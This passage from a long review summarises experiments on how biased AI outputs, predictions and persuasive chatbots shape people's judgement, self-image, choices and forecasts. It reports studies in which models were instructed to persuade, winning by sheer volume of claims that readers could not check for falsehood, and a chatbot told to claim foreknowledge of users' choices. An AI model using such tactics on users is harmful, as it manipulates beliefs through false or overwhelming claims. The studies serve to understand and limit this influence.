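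Vicente and Matute considered two reasons for the errors that remained. Participants may have stopped looking carefully while the AI was helping them and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from its answers. Samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells provide some evidence that they learned a rule. The AI had never labelled such samples and no answer was correct, but people who had used it put an average of 2.9 out of five into the category that its errors favoured, compared with 2.2 for people who had not. In the third experiment, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7.

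*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) replicated the result in a task about medical training. People who had used the AI again made more errors, both while using it and after it was removed. Vicente and Matute took part in all these studies, so a replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence than another of their own.

Some independent evidence shows that habits formed around an AI can persist. In *Role Reversals*, published in Communications of the ACM, researchers at Washington University describe a bargaining game in which people could reject an unfair offer at a cost to themselves. Participants rejected more unfair offers when they thought their choices would train an AI, and they continued to do so after the AI was gone. However, their habit came from trying to teach the AI, not from picking up a bias from its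 outputs.

### What protects a reader's own judgement

Asking people to answer before they see the model's answer may help them catch its errors in the case at hand, but it does not stop them from learning its bias. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors' ability to catch an AI's errors depends on thinking for themselves first. But every participant in Glickman and Sharot's face and dot experiments answered first, and their first answers still became biased.

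Working unaided first did not protect people from the AI's errors. In the third experiment of 2023, people who had already classified 40 tissue samples alone, with few errors, misclassified 37% of the critical samples once they had the AI's help, the same rate as people who had used it from the start. Recording the answers people give before they see the AI's is still worthwhile, because an organisation that stores only final decisions cannot tell whether its staff's own judgement is drifting.

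#### Warnings and error rates

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments, using the same tissue task. In the first, they told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. While using the AI, the groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29% of the critical samples, respectively. After the AI was removed, they misclassified 7%, 13% and 19%. The clearest difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group with no figure, and it was significant only in the second half of the phase with the AI. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups, who were given equivalent information, did not differ significantly.

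The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, so ignorance of the rate does not explain why they followed the AI. Ignorance does not explain much in Kovach and colleagues' age experiment either, since disclosing the AI's accuracy changed little. A prominent mention of error may work by making people check more often, whatever they already believe about the model.

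The second experiment tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. With the warning, errors on the critical samples fell from about 30% to 17% while participants had the AI, and from about 28% to 14% after its removal. The third experiment repeated this comparison and found a smaller difference. With the AI, warned participants misclassified 32% of the critical samples and unwarned participants 35%, compared with 4% for people working alone.

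In the third experiment, the rates after the AI was removed were 15% for people who had been warned, 24% for people who had not, and 6% for people who had worked alone throughout. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the lasting bias, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the people who had worked alone. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups, and they did not differ significantly either. In the first two experiments, the researchers tested whether the messages changed how people classified the evenly split samples, and neither kind of message had a significant effect.

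A warning about bias can also make people less likely to trust a fair model, as Gaba and colleagues found in work cited by Vicente and Matute. Other researchers, including Vered and colleagues, found that participants followed an AI's incorrect recommendations even after being told that its advice might be wrong.

#### Explanations, training and uncertainty

Explaining a model's output has not reliably reduced over-reliance on it. Vicente and Matute's review of earlier research describes some studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. One reason may be that explanations also persuade people to accept the output. In Allan and colleagues' experiments, counter-stereotypical descriptions written by the language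 model GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than counter-stereotypical recommendations without descriptions, but the model's stereotypical descriptions still amplified bias.

Training may not fully protect professionals from a model's errors. Michael Sjoding, who worked on an earlier study in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, said there was "still optimism" that specific training would help, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*. But all 44 physicians in a randomised trial published in May 2026 had received formal training in using AI, and their diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% when researchers had planted errors in the AI's output and 84.9% otherwise, according to janbeger's newsletter post *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*. The trial did not compare them with untrained physicians, who might have done worse.

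It makes sense to show users a model's uncertainty, because the arithmetic of the face example implies that a calibrated probability need not amplify the bias in the training labels. But Glickman and Sharot's network gave only one of two answers, so their face experiment did not test whether showing "60% sad" would have left users less biased. There is also reason for caution because the radiologists in the previous section saw probabilities and became less accurate when the model was unsure.

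Giving people feedback about the right answer may work better. In the face and tissue experiments, people in the main phases saw the AI's answers but never the correct ones, so nothing corrected the bias as it grew. The dot experiment showed that accurate answers can improve people's own judgement within 30 trials. Such answers are hard to get outside a laboratory. A recruiter never learns how a rejected candidate would have performed, and a clinician may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

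### Do these results apply outside the laboratory?

These experiments lasted minutes and had little at stake. Participants in the most recent tissue experiment received £1.30 for about 13 minutes' work on a fictional disease. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology, an outside expert, told Scientific American that the 2023 study's premise was "not consistent with medical imaging". Another outside expert told the magazine that the design was almost flawless as psychology, leaving aside the diagnostic setting.

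One advantage of the artificial task is that people working alone made almost no errors on the critical samples, so the extra errors must have come from the AI. But the task leaves out much that might protect a professional, such as years of experience, colleagues to consult and a patient who returns if the treatment fails. We therefore can't assume that the 24% or 33% figure would hold in a hospital.

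Expertise alone is probably not enough to protect users from a model's bias. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates people's ability to tell cases apart from their threshold for saying yes. Experts were better than novices at telling cases apart, but an AI's recommendations lowered both groups' thresholds by the same amount. An organisation that checked only overall performance could miss such a shift. The experiment was again short, with 20 trials, and it measured judgements made with the AI present.

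Because the experiments were short, they could understate or overstate how much bias a model leaves in its users. In the face and dot experiments, people became more biased the longer they worked with the biased system, so a year of daily use might bias them more than an hour does. But the tissue experiments tested people right after they stopped using the AI, and the bias might fade by the next day. Glickman and Sharot say that how long it lasts has yet to be studied.

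*Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, describes a clinician named Rickard who treated children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney. The hospital was running a model for these patients in a silent trial, meaning that its predictions did not guide their care. Rickard nevertheless began to anticipate what the model would predict. Over three years, the share of children she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58%, which the hospital considers an improvement.

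The hospital's researchers call this "induced belief revision" and say it can come from repeated exposure to a model's inputs and outputs, or from collecting and labelling its training data. SickKids gives Rickard as an example of the second. Her case suggests that working on a model can change a clinician's practice for years, but it involves one person with no comparison group, and the model's outputs may not have caused the change.

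## What predictions about people do to their self-image and choices

Most of the experiments so far asked people to judge something other than themselves, such as a stranger's age, an X-ray or a sample of invented tissue. A prediction about oneself is different because the reader can affect whether it comes true. A counsellor who reads that a pupil has a 60% chance of graduating can decide how far to believe it and whether to help, but a pupil who reads it can study harder and improve those odds, or lose heart and drop out.

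The pupil also knows things about herself that the model does not, which should make her harder to persuade. But people are often unsure what they are like, and they look for evidence. According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972, they find some of it by watching their own behaviour. Someone who thinks of herself as an introvert may start to doubt it when she notices that she is enjoying a large party. A model's prediction can affect a person's self-image in a similar way, since it often summarises what they have done before.

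Unlike rocks classified by a geologist, people may see themselves and act differently once they know which category experts have put them in. The experts may then have to revise the category because its members have changed. The philosopher Ian Hacking called these changes "looping effects".

A student who expects to do well in mathematics and then gets a poor test result can lower her opinion of her ability, doubt that the test was marked properly, or study harder so that the next result confirms her original view. *When and Why the Self-Concept Changes in Response to Self-Relevant Feedback* (Brotzeller, 2026) describes these responses and reports nine studies of when people change their view of themselves. Participants changed it more when the feedback was further from what they already believed, and more after negative than positive feedback. Some participants in such studies may report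 a change because they think the researcher wants one. Brotzeller found that this mattered under specific conditions but did not explain the results as a whole.

### False results from a genetic test

Researchers can separate a prediction's influence from its accuracy by giving people made-up results, assigned at random so that they are unrelated to the truth.

Several of these experiments used genetic tests. A genetic risk score predicts a person's risk of a condition by combining many small statistical associations between gene variants and that condition, so it can stand in for the output of a machine-learning model. The comparison is imperfect because people may see their genes as fixed but think they can change a prediction based on last month's behaviour.

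Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, told 76 healthy young adults that they were studying the genetics of stress. They took a cheek swab from each person and pretended to analyse it. At a second visit, usually 3 to 10 days later, each participant received a report with a personal risk scale and what looked like a printout from a DNA laboratory. Twenty-six people read that they had a high risk of being very susceptible to stress, and 25 read that they had a low risk. The other 25 read that they had a low risk of stress susceptibility but a high risk of type 2 diabetes. The researchers included this third group to check whether any bad news would have the same effect.

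Everyone then took a standard stress test. Participants had five minutes to prepare a speech about why they suited their favourite job and five minutes to give it. They then spent five minutes counting backwards from 2043 in steps of 17. A camera recorded them throughout, and two committee members in laboratory coats watched without encouraging them.

People with the "high stress" result rated their concern about it at 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4 in the low-risk group and 1.9 in the diabetes group. The effect on restlessness was less consistent. The "high stress" group was more restless than the low-risk group right after reading the report. After the stress test, it was more restless than the diabetes group but no longer differed significantly from the low-risk group.

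The false results had no detectable effect on participants' physical response to stress. The stress test raised cortisol (a stress hormone), blood pressure and heart rate by similar amounts in all three groups. The results also did not affect participants' short-term memory or how much stress they recalled from the previous three months. One reason may be that the report was not very persuasive. The "high stress" group averaged only 3.0 out of 5 when asked how far they agreed that they had a high genetic sensitivity to stress.

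An earlier experiment by Turnwald and colleagues (2019) did find bodily effects. According to Vogel and colleagues, people who believed they carried a genetic risk for obesity responded physically in ways that matched this belief, for example in how their heart and lungs worked during exercise. In some cases, the belief had a larger effect than the actual genetic risk. Vogel and colleagues suggest that their own result was weaker because people experience stress all the time, so their participants probably had firm views about how they handled it, which one report could do little to change.

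Accurate results can also affect the people who receive them. Vogel and colleagues cite a study of people with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Those who knew they had the variant did worse on memory tests than those who didn't know. The variant cannot explain this difference because both groups had it, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

### A mood meter that moved at random

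People should be the best judges of their own mood. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, tested whether they would still accept an algorithm's assessment of it. They asked twelve people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As the participants typed, a gauge called the E-meter moved above the text, and a caption said that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative their writing was. In fact, the gauge moved at random after each word of more than four letters, with a slight drift in one direction.

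People gave the E-meter a median accuracy rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many rated it accurate as inaccurate. Several tested it while they wrote. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and concluded that it associated both words with something good. Others excused its mistakes, for example by saying they hadn't written enough for it to work with. Three people's comments suggested that they thought it could detect how they really felt, even when their writing gave a different impression.

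The study shows that people can accept random feedback about their mood, but with only twelve participants it can't show how many do. Four of them were contacts of the researchers, who were still fixing the system between sessions. A meter that drifts up or down will match the general tone of many texts by chance. The researchers asked whether people believed the meter but did not ask whether it changed how they felt.

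Springer and colleagues also describe an earlier study of KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. The program showed users a short written description of themselves and let them correct it. Users hesitated to make corrections even when they disagreed with the description or found it unflattering.

### Why real risk results seldom change behaviour

Companies and researchers have often hoped that genetic tests would lead people to exercise more or stop smoking. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) combined 18 trials that compared people who received a genetic risk estimate with people who received another kind of estimate or none.

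A review of trials that gave people genetic test results found no significant effect on any behaviour. The odds of quitting smoking were 0.92 times as high for people who received their results as for those in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.35; six studies with 2,663 people). Physical activity hardly differed between the groups. Diet came closest to a significant effect, with an improvement of 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.24). Receiving the results did not make people more depressed or anxious. Most of the trials had weaknesses that could have biased their findings, and the review covers research only up to February 2015.

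One trial shows how a prediction can fail to change behaviour. In *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, Godino, van Sluijs and colleagues (2016) gave 569 middle-aged English adults advice about avoiding type 2 diabetes. One third received only the advice. Another third also received an estimate of their lifetime risk based on 23 gene variants, and the rest also received a risk estimate based on ordinary facts such as age, weight and family history. Eight weeks later, participants wore a heart-rate and movement monitor for six days.

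The estimates changed what people believed, but most of the change faded within eight weeks. Before the trial, people in the genetic group put their risk at 39 on average, while their average genetic estimate was 18%. After they read the estimates, their average fell to 33. If their ratings and the estimates are both percentages of lifetime risk, the group moved about 30% of the way toward the prediction, which is close to the weight people usually give to advice. Eight weeks later, the average was back up to 38, though the group's beliefs were still more accurate than those of people who had received no estimate.

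Physical activity did not change significantly. The trial was designed to detect a difference of about 20 to 25 minutes of walking a day, and the confidence interval for the genetic estimate excluded an effect that large. Most participants had overestimated their risk, so the typical result was reassuring and gave them little reason to exercise more.

These null results are compatible with the false-feedback experiments because the two kinds of study measured different things. Vogel and colleagues gave people an alarming result and asked minutes later how they felt. The health trials mostly gave people modest, accurate estimates and checked weeks or months later whether they had changed a habit. Quitting smoking takes much more effort than worrying about a result, and many smokers already know they should quit.

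Averages could also hide opposite reactions, since people might exercise more after learning that their risk is high and less after learning that it is low. Hollands and colleagues checked for this by comparing people with and without the risky variants, but found no clear evidence of it.

### Advertisements and recommendations as labels

Customers can guess what a company's model has inferred about them from what the company shows them. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) argued that people treat a targeted advertisement as a label. Someone who sees an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product, and knows that an algorithm chose it because of her browsing, may come to see herself as greener and become more interested in buying it. In their experiments, advertisements had this effect only when the label plausibly fitted the person's past behaviour.

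Recommendations can have a similar effect. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) describes how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Brown also imagines a man called Hao, who has always known that he is bisexual but has given it little thought during a long marriage to a woman. After his social media feed fills with LGBTQ+ content, he decides to explore this side of himself.

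In Brown's other invented case, a woman resists the description. Farah grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now considers herself progressive. When her feed shows her content for conservative Muslim women, she concludes that she must still behave like one, so she spends more time with progressive friends and less with her relatives.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting algorithms settle such questions. Algorithms generalise from other people with similar data, and Doyle argues that what a person believes, wants and intends is for that person to decide. Brown replies that Hao and House used the algorithm's recommendations to raise a question about themselves, as they might have used a friend's remark, and then answered it on their own.

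This reply works only if the recommendation reflects something about the person. Hao may see LGBTQ+ content because he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents, and Farah may see conservative content because of where she lives in London. If so, Farah has distanced herself from her family to overcome a trait she may not have. Feeds usually don't come with reasons for their suggestions, which a friend could provide.

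Even a recommendation based on behaviour is weaker evidence about a person than it may seem. Social media systems mainly predict whether someone will watch, like, comment or share. As Brown points out, a person may watch a video because she enjoys it, because it is eye-catching, because she hates it, or because someone interrupted her while it was on the screen. A model can correctly predict that she will watch without identifying the reason.

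There is also a risk of counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did when they treated a model's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. If Hao's feed reflects what he has clicked on, it contains little that he could not have learned from his own browsing history. It may draw his attention to a pattern, but it is not a second witness. Brown would like platforms to explain their recommendations and let users control them, which would at least help people to tell a pattern in their behaviour from a fact about their postcode. (Recommendations can also change what people like, which is a separate problem.)

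### A chatbot that made no prediction

An AI can change how people describe themselves without predicting anything about them. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 92 Americans to rate themselves from 0 to 100 on twenty personality traits. Participants then chatted with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes and rated themselves again. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the rest discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. The researchers also had the model rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged the ratings.

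After personal conversations, people's ratings were closer to the chatbot's. The total difference across the twenty traits fell from 4.19 to 3.83 (1 is the full length of one trait's scale), or about 1.8 points out of 100 per trait. After impersonal conversations, the shift was about 0.8 points and was not statistically significant. Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said they had not noticed any change in how they saw themselves.

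Only 13 of the 1,919 conversational turns mentioned any of the traits, so participants were probably not responding to the chatbot's description of them. Li and colleagues think that participants picked up the chatbot's personality from its language, as people do with each other. But the study used only one chatbot personality. If GPT-4o gave itself flattering ratings, participants may have just felt better about themselves after a pleasant conversation. Testing a gloomy or quarrelsome chatbot would help separate these explanations.

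The researchers describe the shift as short-term. The finding is a useful warning for studies of predictions, because a person who discusses her results with a chatbot may change her view of herself for reasons that have nothing to do with the results.

### Newcomb's problem for a dollar

A prediction can also affect people who never learn what it is. Naito and Shirado's *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) showed this in four studies with 1,305 people, using Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory.

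*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the usual version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A person sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor that is usually right has already examined her and put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone.

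The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and nothing she does now can change that, so taking both boxes always gives her $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Causal decision theorists favour taking both for this reason, since they judge an action by what it causes. Evidential decision theorists judge an action by what one should expect to find if one takes it. They favour taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find a million dollars in it, while people who take both usually find it empty.

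In Naito and Shirado's version, Box A always held $1 and Box B held either $3 or nothing. They told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice and that the contents of Box B could no longer change, but did not reveal the prediction or say how accurate the AI was.

| Participant's choice | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
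| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

In the first study, 41 of 100 participants gave up the guaranteed dollar and took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random picker wheel determined the contents. The second study repeated the comparison with 601 people. The third used hypothetical stories without money at stake and added predictions by a human expert. The table shows how often participants gave up the guaranteed gain.

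| Study | No prediction | AI prediction | Human prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 41% | Not tested |
| Second, without interaction | 15.3% | 45% | Not tested |
| Second, with interaction | 15.3% | 42% | Not tested |
| Third, hypothetical stories | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

In the first two studies combined, an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The odds about doubled in the first study and roughly quadrupled in the second.

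Whatever the AI predicted, people who took only Box B earned $1 less than they would have by taking both boxes. About 43% of the people who faced the AI took only Box B, so the average loss was about 43 cents. That is 10.7% of the $4 available if the AI always predicts "only Box B", and 42.9% of the $1 available if it always predicts "both boxes".

In the interactive part of the second study, a chatbot first asked participants about their spending, their attitude to luck and their regrets. The researchers had instructed it to end by describing each participant's personality and claiming to know what they would do next. These participants were no more likely to give up the dollar than people who only read that an AI had made a prediction.

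None of the AI systems in these experiments predicted anything. In the first study, the researchers programmed the system to answer "only Box B" for everyone. The results therefore show what people do when they believe an AI has predicted their behaviour. A system with a proven record might affect them more.

In one story from the third study, a job applicant is waiting to hear from a company that has already decided whether to make an offer, based on a prediction of whether the applicant will interview elsewhere. Declining another interview cannot affect the decision, but some participants declined it anyway. They did so more often in these stories when the predictor was a human expert than when it was an AI (odds ratio 1.67). They did not necessarily think the human was a better predictor, since some wrote that they would not want to work for a company that used AI in this way, which is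 a good reason to accept the other interview.

### Did participants reason from the prediction?

Naito and Shirado's explanation is that the AI led people to reason evidentially. Their own figures allow a check. Suppose a participant thinks that the AI has a probability *p* of being right, whichever choice she makes. On evidential reasoning, her expected payments are:

$$\text{only Box B} = 3p \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes} = 1 + 3(1-p) = 4 - 3p$$

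Taking only Box B is better when 3*p* is greater than 4 − 3*p*, so *p* must exceed two thirds. The smaller prize raises this threshold from 50.05% in the original problem, where the closed box may hold a thousand times as much as the open one.

In the second study, participants who faced the AI gave it, on average, about a 62% chance of predicting their choice. At 62%, taking only Box B is worth $1.86 and taking both boxes is worth $2.14. A typical participant who reasoned evidentially should therefore have taken both boxes, just like one who reasoned causally.

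People who took only Box B did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both boxes did. Some participants no doubt thought the AI was right more than two thirds of the time, but if they were the ones who gave up the dollar, the two groups' ratings should have differed clearly.

Naito and Shirado conclude that what they call internal coherence, a person's tendency to act as she expects to, is also necessary. Someone who believes that the AI has foreseen her intentions may still think she can change her mind at the last moment without affecting anything, and so take both boxes. Internal coherence could explain why people with the same belief about the AI chose differently. But it does not remove the two-thirds threshold, because the calculation above already assumes perfect coherence.

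The direct evidence for this explanation is also limited. A statistical model that mixed causal and evidential reasoning fitted the choices best, but only slightly better than one with evidential reasoning alone. Because each participant made only one choice, the researchers could estimate coherence only for whole groups. They found an 82.6% probability that it was higher with the AI than with the random device, which they acknowledge is not decisive.

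The survey may have missed part of what participants believed. Participants estimated how often the AI would predict the choice they had just made, but evidential reasoning also depends on how well it would have predicted the other choice. A participant who took only Box B and gave the AI a 62% chance of predicting this would have reasoned correctly if she thought it had more than a 71% chance of predicting the other choice, had she made it.

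Other participants tried to outwit the AI. Some wrote that they expected it to see them as cautious and predict that they would take both boxes, so they took only Box B. This was a mistake under either theory, because if the AI had predicted "both boxes", Box B was empty and taking it alone paid nothing.

The experiments are strong evidence that mentioning an AI prediction changes people's choices, but weaker evidence about why. Participants who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, so ignorance about AI is an unlikely explanation. Participants more willing to take risks were also more likely to give it up.

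Whether giving up the dollar is a mistake depends on one's view of Newcomb's problem. Naito and Shirado do not consider giving it up irrational in itself. Neal argues that people should take both boxes whenever the predictor relies on statistical patterns, as machine-learning models do. He thinks the answer changes only if the predictor is almost perfect, which would require it to simulate a person's thoughts. The person deciding might then be the simulation herself without knowing it, and her choice might determine what went into the box. No present technology can simulate a person's thoughts, so on Neal's account the job applicant should go to the other interview.

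### Five rounds with the same prediction

Outside the laboratory, people often see whether predictions about them come true. In the fourth study, 201 people played the game five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. It always predicted "only Box B" for 100 of them and "both boxes" for the other 101. The participants did not know the predictions were fixed.

The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, although the system's prediction method never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

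The improvement came from the group for which the AI always predicted "both boxes". By the last round, only 30.6% of this group still took Box B alone, so the prediction was right for about 69% of them. In the other group, the share taking only Box B stayed at about half.

The prediction could come true without changing how participants saw themselves. In the "both boxes" group, Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and could earn a dollar in the next round by taking both. The prediction came true at least partly because it determined the payments, much as a bank's prediction of default can come true because it raises the borrower's interest rate.

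Naito and Shirado also point out that 30.6% is twice the rate in the second study's random condition, and infer that the AI still influenced people after repeated failures. The comparison is loose, because people in the random condition played only once. Also, not everyone in the "both boxes" group saw the AI fail, since its prediction was correct whenever they took both boxes.

Participants' belief in the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58% on average, but the study's regression results show it rising by about 1 point per round in the group where the AI always predicted "both boxes" and falling by about 1.3 points per round in the other. People whose behaviour had moved toward the prediction thus came to rate the AI as slightly more accurate.

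## Language models as forecasters and advisers

Wisconsin's counsellors saw a score and a label and had to work out the reasons for themselves. A language model can give reasons for its forecast. These help a reader judge the forecast, but they may also persuade her when they are wrong. The model also adapts its answers to what she has written, including any opinion she has revealed. Because many people consult the same few models, an error in one can reach many readers at once.

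### Forecasting with a good assistant and a bad one

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on forecasting with a language model. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the dollar's price in roubles and the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. Each person was randomly assigned one of three chatbots to consult. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The second was the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model, instructed not to give forecasts.

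People with the superforecasting assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and those with the deliberately poor assistant made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two assisted groups was not significant, although the poor assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When the researchers asked each assistant directly for the number of sea arrivals, the poor one's answer was 471% too high and the good one's was 20% too high. Much of the similarity between the groups is due to one question about Bitcoin's computing power. Without it, the improvements were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the poor one, but the researchers ran this analysis only after seeing the data.

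The experiment did not isolate why bad advice helped, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. One possible reason is that most people have no idea how many migrants cross the Mediterranean in a month, so even a poor estimate improves on a guess that is a thousand times too high. Before the researchers trimmed extreme answers, the averages of the three groups differed by up to a factor of a thousand on some questions. The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment does not show how people would have done without one.

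Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, studied how people use a language model to forecast. Small teams in Berkeley forecast real events that people were betting on at Polymarket, a prediction market, and each member entered a separate forecast. Ming scored the forecasts by squared error multiplied by 100, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 25. She then grouped the people who had a language model by how they had worked with it.

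| Forecaster | People | Average error score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four models alone, average | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The people who used the model to check a guess they had already made did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. According to Ming, they used the model to support their reasoning when they could have used it to challenge that reasoning.

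This was a pilot study, and two of its groups had only nine members. Ming sorted people after the fact, so the back-and-forth reasoners may have been better forecasters already. They scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. The "adopted the model's answer" label is also doubtful, because that group's error was larger than the weakest model's error on its own (7.1).

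Another 30 people worked with a model that Ming had retrained to ask questions and withhold answers. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main study. The people who would otherwise have copied the model's answers scored 14.9, about the same as people with no AI. Users disliked this assistant, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10.

### AI forecasters against the best human ones

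How far readers should move toward an AI's forecast depends on its accuracy, and the accuracy of AI forecasts has improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which regularly tests AI systems against human forecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had an average squared loss of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

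Results from live contests are similar. The forecasting site Metaculus matches a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI systems, or "bots". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer 2026 lead about 94% of the time. However, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

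In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. But Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the cup covers only four months.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, but some of its objections are sound. The human benchmark dates from 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone on it and seldom updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss forecasts with one another and keep updating them. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with age and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

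Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. Many ForecastBench questions already have a betting market, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten those prices, after correcting for the number of tests. The 527 include the superforecasters' median, so the objection applies to the superforecasters as well as to the AI systems.

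The best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Ordinary chatbots' forecasts are slightly worse. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

Someone making a decision often needs a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if they take a particular action. A school counsellor, for example, may want to know how likely a pupil is to graduate with a tutor and without one. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, and they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones, so success in forecasting tournaments is weak evidence that a model can advise people on what to do.

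### What makes model-written text persuasive

Text can change beliefs whether or not it is accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each persuader moved people's ratings than the control conversation did.

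| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Leading entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000.

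The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

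Tailoring a message to its reader may not make it much more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results: Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects a year later.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21.

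Most of this influence faded within months. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. These effects came from single conversations, and people who consult a chatbot daily may renew them before they fade.

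The researchers instructed these models to persuade, so the results show how model-written text can affect readers, not how ordinary answers do. An ordinary forecast can also mislead. If a model lists a dozen reasons to expect a recession and two against, a reader may take the longer list as stronger evidence, even though the model could have written a dozen reasons for either side.

### Writing assistants that lean one way

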